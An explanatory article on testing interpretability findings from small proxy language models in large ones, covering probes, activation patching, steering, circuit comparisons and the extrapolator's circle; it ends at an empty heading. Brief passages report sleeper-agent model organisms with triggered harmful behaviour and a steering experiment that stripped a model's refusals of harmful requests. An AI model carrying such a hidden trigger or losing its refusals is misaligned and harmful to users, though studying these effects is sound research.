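# Testing interpretability findings from small models directly in large ones

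## What is a proxy model, and how is its finding tested in the target?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often work on small models, which take little compute to run and are easy to analyze, although many of their questions concern large ones. A *proxy model* is a smaller or simpler model that someone studies to learn about another model, called the *target model*. The target is usually larger, and people outside the company that built it often can't examine its internals.

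Suppose a researcher gives a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones to a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model computes long lists of other numbers as it processes each statement, and the researcher records one of these lists per statement. Treated as points in space, the recorded lists form two clusters, and true statements score high and false ones low along some direction in that space. The researcher then wants to know whether a model 400 times larger has a similar direction.

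Copying a direction from the small model into the large one is not enough to test the finding. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) covers two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, and an activation is a list of 3,072 numbers in Llama-3.2-3B but 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even where the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number to mean the same thing in both models. So unless someone first fits a function that translates one model's activations into the other's, the researcher can only carry over the claim and has to test it again in the large model.

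The answer can come out differently at the two ends. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), simple classifiers for truth failed to generalise on any of six topics in Llama-2-7B. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct every classifier generalised from plain statements to negated ones on all six. Someone who had studied only the 7-billion-parameter model might have concluded that language models have no consistent direction for truth. (The two models also come from different generations, so size may not be the whole reason.)

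Each classifier in that comparison came from the model it was tested on, so these are independent findings in two models. Researchers carry a finding over when they take a result from the proxy and test it in the target. Very often they test nothing in the target and assume that what holds in the small model holds in the large one.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then keeps a running list for each token, called the *residual stream*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to an information highway, while *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory. Memory is perhaps the better comparison, because each stage of the model adds to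 what is already there and leaves the rest in place.

Those stages are the *layers*. Models usually have a few dozen, and Gemma-2-2b has 26 while Gemma-2-9b has 42. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes MLPs as the place where models often transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final residual stream into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine how likely each token is to come next. The researcher with the true and false statements was recording *activations*, each of which is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

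A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the stream of the next token, so the stream at C contains a trace of B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an *induction head*, attends to C because of that trace and raises the logit for C. Researchers worked out this mechanism in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. According to Barez and colleagues, the principle still holds in larger models, though the details are more complicated.

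### Reading and intervening

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. The direction for truth in the opening example is a probe of the simplest kind. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses, which the researcher then has to check by changing something inside the model.

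Activation patching and ablation are two ways to test whether part of a model affects its behaviour. *Activation patching* runs the model on two prompts that differ in some respect, then reruns it on one of them with a single activation swapped in from the other. If the output shifts toward the other prompt's answer, that activation carries information the model uses. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a component or a direction to see what stops working. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit that passes such tests typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour, so it is rarely a complete explanation.

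*Steering* adds a chosen direction, the *steering vector*, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives beginners a simple steering exercise. The beginner runs 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones through GPT-2 Small (an old and very small model from OpenAI), subtracts the average sad activation from the average happy one at a middle layer, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. A second language model then rates how happy the text sounds, and the rating should go up.

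Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. The last tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a network that researchers train to break activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. All of these methods need controls, which matter a good deal when the model is large.

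### Kinds of proxy

The smallest proxies are toy networks that researchers train from scratch on one task, such as addition on a clock face. A complete explanation of such a network is practical because it has few enough parts to examine them all. Researchers who suspect that a result depends on a training choice can also change that choice and retrain the network.

Experiments are easy to repeat on small language models, which learn from ordinary text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from throughout training. Trott used four model sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size and 16 saved copies from each run, and ran all 576 versions on a 2022 Mac laptop. Nobody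 can do this with a frontier model, which normally has only one training run and no public record of its intermediate stages.

A proxy can be too small, though, to show a result that appears in larger models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to look for a model's internal record of which items in a prompt belong together. The probes finished at or barely above chance in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.71 in those with one billion or more.

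If the target belongs to a model family, a smaller model from that family is often the natural choice of proxy. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B accept the same prompts and have much the same design, so a researcher can repeat an experiment with few changes. A similar design may matter more than a similar size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit in six models and found that the type of attention predicted a circuit's shape more reliably than the number of parameters did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and ablation disabled them cleanly. In models whose heads share nothing, the circuits were spread out and hard to disable. Six models is a small sample, and the models with grouped-query attention are newer and differ from the older ones in other ways too. Still,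 it seems sensible to choose a proxy with the target's type of attention when one is available.

Finally, a researcher can fine-tune a small model (train it a little further) until it shows a behaviour of interest, such as pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers call the result a *model organism*. It is an easy way to get a test case where the right answer is known. Nanda gives the example of a lie detector, which nobody can evaluate without a model that lies at known moments. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models with a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. A simple probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring over 99 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. However, a behaviour planted on purpose may leave a much clearer mark in a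 model than one that arose by itself in ordinary training.

A proxy model, in the sense used above, is a separate model with its own computations. This can be confused with two related uses of the word "proxy". Barez and colleagues use "proxy model" for sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which reconstruct the target's own activations in a more readable form. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses "proxy task" for a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal.

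### From a finding to a test

In *How I think about my research process*, Nanda divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. Researchers who explore in a proxy model and run the decisive tests in a target model need an extra step between the two, in which they translate their claim about the proxy into one about the target. They might translate a claim about the direction that tracks truth as follows.

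1. Explore in the proxy. The researcher fits probes at every layer, patches heads, rewrites the prompts and follows up whatever looks odd. No plan is necessary, and Nanda reckons that this stage often takes more than half of a project.
2. State the hypothesis in a form that could turn out false: "One direction in the middle layers separates true statements from false ones, and the model relies on it when someone asks whether a statement is true."
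3. Turn the hypothesis into a prediction about the target. Everything peculiar to the proxy has to go. Layer 8 of 16 becomes "about halfway up", and the direction itself becomes a recipe for finding one. The prediction also needs a number, for instance that a probe will classify at least 85 percent of new statements correctly, negated ones included, and that steering along the direction will reverse at least half of the model's verdicts.
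4. Fix the test and its controls before looking at the target: which prompts, which layers, what result counts as failure, and what the same procedure yields with a random direction.
5. Run it.
6. Revise the hypothesis, reject it, or act on it.

Steps 3 and 4 are the easiest to skip, because by then the researcher already believes the result. Nanda warns that a hypothesis can feel convincing without being true. One remedy is to write down the test before running it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an automated system, HYVE, that always does this. Before testing a component, it writes a plan that states the prediction, the procedure, the activations to change and the result that would support or refute the claim. Refuted claims are added to the system's working context, and the next hypothesis has to account for them.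 HYVE works within a single model, but the routine doesn't require that.

A failed prediction can have more than one explanation. The target may have no such direction, or it may have one at three quarters of its depth when the researcher tested only the layer halfway up. The researcher can search the other layers, but that is exploration again, so any direction found there needs a new prediction and fresh prompts.

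### What each stage costs

As a common rule of thumb, running a transformer takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose the proxy has one billion parameters and 500 attention heads, the target has 400 billion parameters and 16,000 heads, and the test set has 200 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens in total. The times below assume hardware that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the rate of one modern data-centre GPU.

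| | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One run over the prompts | 2 × 10¹³ operations (0.05 seconds) | 8 × 10¹⁵ operations (20 seconds) |
| Patching every head in turn | 10¹⁶ operations (25 seconds) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations (89 hours) |
| A fixed test of 25 runs | 5 × 10¹⁴ operations (about 1 second) | 2 × 10¹⁷ operations (8 minutes) |

A run over the prompts takes 400 times as long in the target, and a full sweep takes 12,800 times as long, or 89 hours on one GPU instead of 25 seconds, because the target also has 32 times as many heads to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this poor scaling of patching experiments among the field's obstacles. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford one such sweep, but exploration requires a great many, most of which lead nowhere. Nanda advises making a new plot every few minutes, which is impossible if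 each one needs an 89-hour sweep. Somebody also has to look at the results, and according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the head-by-head inspection that uncovered induction heads in small models becomes infeasible from about 70 billion parameters.

The arithmetic is rough because it leaves out a part of attention that grows with the length of the prompt. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, only the active ones count. Attribution patching is a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, but it misses some interactions between components. Researchers can use it to choose where to look in a large model, then check a handful of places with exact patching.

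Shortcuts of this kind do not solve the separate problem of memory. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that the weights of a model with 530 billion parameters fill about a terabyte of GPU memory, so a researcher needs many GPUs across several machines before the first experiment can start. They also examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. The survey is now two years old, and the models people study have improved since.

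The fixed test takes eight minutes because the proxy has already narrowed the search from 16,000 heads and every layer to one or two places. But because the test is designed around the proxy, it will miss a mechanism that exists only in the target.

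## Which parts of a small-model finding can carry over?

A finding usually contains several claims, and some can hold in the large model while others fail. For example, *Architecture, Not Scale* uses a name-tracking test in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom came home, Tom handed the keys to". The score is the logit for Anna minus the logit for Tom. Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads (numbered from zero), scored 0.408 on average. Ablating head 8 of layer 12 lowered the score by 0.231, more than ablating any other head.

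The table splits this finding into seven claims and gives a prediction for each in Pythia-6.9B (32 layers of 32 heads). The paper did not fit probes or trace the full mechanism in these models, so the entries for the represented information and the whole mechanism are only illustrations.

| Claim | In Pythia-1.4B | Prediction for Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | The model favours the right name | It favours the right name too |
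| The information is represented | A probe can read off which name occurred twice | A new probe, fitted to the target's own activations, can do the same |
| It sits at a certain depth | The most important head is in layer 12 of 24 | The most important head is about halfway up, near layer 16 |
| A component has a certain function | Head 8 of layer 12 supports the right name | Some head supports the right name |
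| A whole mechanism runs | Some heads detect the repeated name, and later ones copy the other name | Heads with these jobs exist and work in the same order |
| An intervention has a certain effect | Ablating the top head lowers the score | Ablating the target's own top head lowers the score |
| The effect has a certain size | The score falls by 0.231 | The score falls by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 |

The claim about head 8 of layer 12 cannot carry over as it stands. Pythia-6.9B has a head with that number, but it is not among the five that matter most for the task. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The model adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so swapping two heads along with their weights would not change the result. Even a second training run of the same small model could put the same function in a different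 head. Layer numbers are not arbitrary in this way, because layers run in a fixed order.

The paper measured each model separately, and nobody made these predictions in advance, but most of them would have come true. Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546. Its most important head was in layer 16, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.250. Whether the size of the effect carried over depends on how the researcher states it, since the drop is almost the same in logits but shrinks from 57 to 46 percent of the score. The choice of proxy matters too. In Pythia-160M the top head was in layer 8 of 12, so a researcher who started there would have looked around layer 21 of the larger model and expected a drop of only 0.1. (Each head's score came from just 20 sentences, so small differences mean little.)

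*What, Where, and How* (2026) makes a similar distinction between claims after comparing two models of computer code. The same concepts had their own circuitry in both models, but that circuitry differed in its depth and in how it built up over the layers. A comparison of only two models could not show whether architecture, training data or chance caused these differences.

### Five axes of correspondence

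Trott asks what it would take for two models to have "the same" circuit and proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond. Circuits correspond functionally if their components do the same job, wherever they are. They correspond developmentally if the components appear at a similar point in training, for instance after about two billion tokens in both models. They correspond positionally if the components sit at the same depth, either absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always halfway up). They correspond relationally if the components connect to others in the same way, as when one type of head always feeds another. Configurational correspondence, the most speculative of the five, means that the components occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

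Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence that two circuits are alike, and disagreement can be informative if it follows from a known difference between the models. None of the axes covers effect size, so a researcher has to check that separately.

To try out the scheme, Trott used the previous-token heads and the 576 versions of Pythia described above. Each version read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head, Trott computed the average share of attention that a token gives to its immediate predecessor:

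R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. An R of 1 would mean that the head always attends to the previous token and to nothing else.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or some two billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between training runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared onset is probably more informative than these correlations, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same moment will correlate highly. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher values of R.

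The position of the heads was much less regular than their timing. Among the nine runs of the smallest model, which differed only in their random seed, the strongest heads tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. It would therefore have been safer to predict when these heads form than where they form.

Trott measured only where the heads attend and ran no ablations, so the experiment cannot show whether the heads do the same job in each model (the functional axis).

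The regular timing may also be partly due to the Pythia models' shared training recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. If previous-token heads behave the same way, a researcher should carry over the equation rather than the figure of two billion tokens.

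### Induction heads across sizes

Induction heads are the strongest candidate for a mechanism that holds across sizes. According to Trott, the evidence supports correspondence on four of the five axes, and the configurational axis may be unexplored. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and defined an induction head by how it behaves on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The definition does not depend on layer or head number, so it applies to a model of any size.

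Olsson and colleagues were testing the larger claim that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, which they defined as a model predicting better as it reads more of a text. They measured this by how much lower the model's loss (its prediction error) was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed no such jump. But when the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token as well as the current one, one-layer models showed the jump too.

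"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents weaker evidence for larger models. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers observed induction heads directly in both small and large models, but they had no ablations for the full-scale ones. There they assumed that the heads' importance carried over, based on correlation and an argument from continuity. Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

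Later work suggests that the finding carries over only in part. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this representation to a model's activations can let the model do the task without examples.

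Yin and Steinhardt gave models ten worked examples and a new question, on 19 tasks, and ablated up to 20 percent of the attention heads. Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, so they ablated each type while sparing the top heads of the other. Ablating induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads hurt models with more than one billion parameters about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads did serious damage even when the top induction heads were spared, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model the two types mattered about equally, so anyone using it as a proxy for the 7-billion-parameter model would have greatly overestimated the importance of induction heads.

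The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads may explain an apparent conflict with earlier results. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites Crosbie and Shutova's finding that ablating the top induction heads significantly harms in-context learning as support for Olsson and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same harm, but not when they spared the function-vector heads. The choice of measure explains even more of the conflict. When in-context learning was measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap in importance shrank with model size. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two separate behaviours, and a finding about one did not carry over to the other, even within a single model.

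Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, and they speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

Even among small models, the same kind of head can matter to very different degrees. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with a strong induction pattern in all eight small open models it examined. These heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating the strongest head clearly harmed copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M but had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 models. *Architecture, Not Scale* found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, although one head had the right attention pattern. The test sequences in that paper repeated only one token before the model had to predict the next, which may have been too hard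 for so small a model.

Changing the prompts can change a circuit as much as changing the model does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four standard tasks and found that a circuit discovered on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that destroying 80 percent of Pythia-6.9B's factual recall required ablating 93 heads when the test used easy facts that all the Pythia models knew, but only four when it used the full set of facts that this model knew. A researcher should therefore check that a circuit survives a change of prompts in the small model before attributing a failed prediction to the large model.

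### An abrupt change in Qwen2.5

Findings about factual recall are less likely to carry over than findings about induction, because the location of factual recall can change within one model family. *Architecture, Not Scale* tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on simple facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. In the smallest model, the most important head was in layer 4, and ablating all the attention heads in layer 0 cut accuracy by 36 percent. In the other two, the most important head was in layer 0, and ablating all the attention heads in that layer cut accuracy by 97 and 93 percent. The location of the name-tracking circuit changed even more, from the last layer in the smallest model to the first layer in the larger ones.

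The paper calls this a phase transition, but with three model sizes, the data show only that something changed between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the change could have been gradual. For the smallest model, the paper also gives the number of ablations needed to break recall as eight in the text but one in the results table.

Layer 0 was critical for both recall and name-tracking in the larger models. Its attention may do something that nearly every task needs. If so, ablating it breaks the model in general and reveals little about where facts are located. The controls ablated heads in other layers, so they cannot rule this out.

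Still, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) independently supports the unusual location, as it also found that Qwen models recall facts in their early attention layers. Llama models recalled facts in their MLPs, even though they use the same grouped-query attention as Qwen. So a proxy with the same type of attention as the target may show how concentrated a circuit will be, but it can be misleading about where the circuit is.

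*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in different architectures with about one billion parameters, and suggests that researchers look for regularities across a whole class of models. For example, mixture-of-experts models of this size may build their circuits for multi-step tasks on top of previous-token heads, though this hypothesis comes from a single model, OLMoE. Researchers would search each new model for its own version of the pattern, without expecting the details to match.

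The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would have been a good proxy for the 7-billion-parameter version, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model would have been a bad one. A researcher could not tell this from the smaller models alone. They would have to examine the 7-billion-parameter model itself, and after doing so they might not need a proxy.

### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of biology have described this problem in animal experiments. Scientists study rats because they cannot do the same experiments on people. To justify extending a result from rats to people, they must show that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if they knew enough about people to show that, they would not need the rat experiments. Daniel Steel named this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) also credits LaFollette and Shanks,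 who discussed it in 1996.

One way to justify extrapolation is what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the target, because they then have few reasons for doubt. The objection applies to any claim about large language models that rests only on tests of small ones.

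Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. The researcher first traces the mechanism in the model stage by stage, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. *Models and mechanisms*, the paper that proposed the method, requires any account of extrapolation to work even when the model and the target differ in relevant ways and when information about the target is limited.

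Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease, and a controlled trial would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise the poison, since metabolism often determines whether a substance causes cancer. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

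The comparison can be even shorter if the mechanism has a late bottleneck, a stage through which every effect must pass. Suppose exposure leads through several stages to damaged DNA, and only damaged DNA leads to cancer. If exposure also damages DNA in human cells, any differences at earlier stages did not block the effect, so nobody has to examine them.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, gives two conditions for a valid inference from model to target. The routes from cause to effect must not work against each other in the model, and the mechanism must run undisturbed in at least some of the target population. The inference then shows only that the cause promotes the effect in the target, by some unknown amount. Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so the inference does not establish that the target has the model's mechanism.

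An induction circuit allows the same kind of shortcut. If a researcher finds an induction head in the target model and confirms its role by ablation, they can conclude that some earlier component supplies the information about which token came before each position, without finding that component.

The circle is also less of a problem for neural networks than for people. If the target is an open-weight model, the researcher can ablate a head, record the result and restore the head without needing ethics approval. The proxy is still useful because finding a mechanism in the target is much more expensive than checking one, as the earlier cost estimate showed.

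### Where the comparison fails

Many circuits have no bottleneck inside the network, because later layers can read an early layer's output directly from the residual stream. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that destroying 80 percent of factual recall in Pythia-160M required ablating 135 of its 144 heads. When a computation is spread this widely, a match at one stage shows that the target model has a similar route, but that route may account for very little of the effect.

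Components can also work against each other, which breaks one of Russo's conditions. In the name-tracking test on Qwen2.5, ablating a random middle-layer head sometimes improved the score. A researcher might find the same helpful head in proxy and target and still be wrong about the overall effect, because the target has stronger heads that lower the score.

The method depends on knowing where differences are likely, and biologists have had much longer to learn this. They have studied a few standard species in depth, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of the fruit fly, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Someone who began with the smallest Qwen2.5 model would have had little reason to suspect that name-tracking would move from the last layer to the first.

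Khosrowi identifies another limit, which is that an intervention's effects are harder to predict when nobody has yet tried it in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed, and the question was whether the poison had caused their cancers. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing, and researchers cannot tell which will happen from data collected before the nets are handed out. This limit hardly matters for ablation or steering in an open-weight model, because the researcher can try the intervention there. It matters more for predictions about future training, which changes the weights and perhaps also the mechanism the prediction was based on. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering.

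The method is weakest when the target model is closed. Without white-box access, researchers cannot observe its internal stages and can compare only its output. Different mechanisms can produce the same output, so researchers can confirm that the target shows the behaviour but cannot test claims about how it produces that behaviour.

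## How do probes, patching and steering test a hypothesis in a large model?

Researchers with white-box access to the target model can test claims about its mechanism directly. They use the same procedures as in the proxy, but negative results are harder to interpret in a large model because there are many more places to look.

### Probing

To test whether the target has a direction for truth halfway up its layers, the researcher runs true and false statements through it, records the activation at the last token of each, and fits a probe to most of them. The usual probe is logistic regression:

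p = σ(w · r + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.

A simpler probe is the difference between the two class means:

d = (average r over true statements) − (average r over false statements).

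A statement counts as true if r · d exceeds some threshold. The same d can serve as a steering vector, so the researcher can test whether one direction both predicts truth and affects the model's output. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) built such directions from 200 pairs of prompts per task. The tasks had no content in common, so shared names or topics could not make two directions look alike.

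A probe on a large model often has more weights than there are statements to train it on. Logistic regression can then usually classify its training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe's accuracy is therefore only informative on statements it wasn't trained on. Ideally those statements come from a different source, because true and false sentences in one dataset may also differ in length or vocabulary, and a probe can pick up on either.

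Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on four-option school science questions to predict which option the model would choose. They kept all the options for each question together in either the training or the test set. They then froze the probes and applied them to another task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and the model picks it from a list. In the middle-to-late layers of both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the probes separated right options from wrong ones perfectly. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, since both tasks have the same layout.

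Another control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score it on held-out statements, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, something is wrong with the scoring. For example, a researcher who tries all 80 layers of a large model and reports the best test score will get a score well above chance by luck alone. Repeating the whole procedure with many different shuffles shows how far above chance luck can push the score.

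A probe can pass these controls and still detect something other than what the researcher thinks. Wong and colleagues also trained probes to identify the winning option, then changed which letter went with which option, without retraining. With the original labels, a probe that detected the option's position would have given the same results as one that detected its letter. After the change, probes applied just after the last option could no longer identify the right letter, but in the middle layers they could still identify the right position. Close to the point where the model answers, they could identify the letter but not the position.

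As with any probe, a pass still leaves open whether the model uses the information.

### Patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, which takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the clean run.

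In each run the researcher records the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered).

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The ratio lets us compare results between a proxy and a target whose logits have different scales. The effects of several components need not add up to 1, so the ratio is not a component's share of the total. A single patch can also overshoot, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For example, a patched difference of 5.5 would give an effect of 1.25.

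Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of "Paris", because components that push against the right answer may not show up in the probability. If the probability is already close to zero in the altered run, a component that lowers it further has no visible effect.

The altered prompt determines what the test is about. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that deal with the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts will not show up. How the prompt is altered also matters. Earlier researchers had added random noise to the subject's tokens, and Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2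 XL this gave a peak two to five times higher than swapping names did. A researcher who alters prompts one way in the proxy and another way in the target could therefore mistake a change of method for a difference between models.

Patching from clean to altered asks which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The researcher can also patch from altered to clean, which asks which activations are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the answers differ when two components feed a third:

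| | Restore one component in the altered run | Disrupt one component in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit needs both components | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
| Either component is enough | The behaviour returns | No effect |

A positive result in either direction applies only to prompts like the ones used. A component that restores the behaviour may also have computed very little itself. A patched activation from a late layer contains the results of all the earlier layers in the clean run, so it can restore the right answer by passing on what an earlier component computed.

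The controls for patching take little compute compared with the search. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that patching nothing reproduces the original output exactly, which catches errors in the code. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two other controls. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit. The other takes activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. Only an effect larger than those in both controls counts as evidence for the circuit.

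### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a scaled vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd,

where α is the strength. To ablate a direction, the researcher first scales it to length 1, giving u, and then subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of h at right angles to u doesn't change.

If adding the direction produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it under those conditions. If removing it stops the behaviour, the model relied on the direction. Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction this way, because strong steering can produce activations that never occur in ordinary text.

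A fair test of steering usually needs more than one strength. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, subtracted a direction for refusal from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At a strength of 0.5 in layer 13, the model began to answer harmful requests it had previously refused. At strengths of 2 and above, the text degenerated into repetition, so testing only a strength of 2 would have revealed little about refusal.

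Ablation has a strength too, although researchers seldom treat it that way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places interventions on a scale where +1 is a neuron's normal value on a true statement, −1 is its value on the matching false statement, and 0 is halfway between. (For a false statement, the two ends swap.) Setting a neuron to zero or to its average, as researchers commonly do, puts it at a point on this scale that varies from prompt to prompt. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two new ones fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A researcher could make a similar prediction about a larger target model, and a whole line is harder to match by accident than a single effect.

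The main control for steering is to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Length matters because adding any sufficiently large vector disturbs a model. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa found a correlation of 0.96 between the length of a steering vector and the disturbance it caused on unrelated prompts. When the intervention removes attention heads, the equivalent control is to remove random heads whose outputs are just as large, as Pandey did.

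The researcher also has to check whether the intervention damages the model more generally. Billa measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts and divided the intended effect by this amount. Pandey silenced a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B that appeared to carry the signal "this statement is wrong". The model then agreed with users' false beliefs 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent, but its accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69 percent before, 70 after). Without the accuracy measurement, the heads might have seemed to hold the model's factual knowledge.

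In the truth example, steering might reverse half of the model's answers by making it output "no" more often. To rule this out, the researcher can also ask "Is this statement false?", where "no" means that the statement is true. If the direction represents truth, steering along it should make "no" more likely for one question and less likely for the other.

### A readable direction may have no effect

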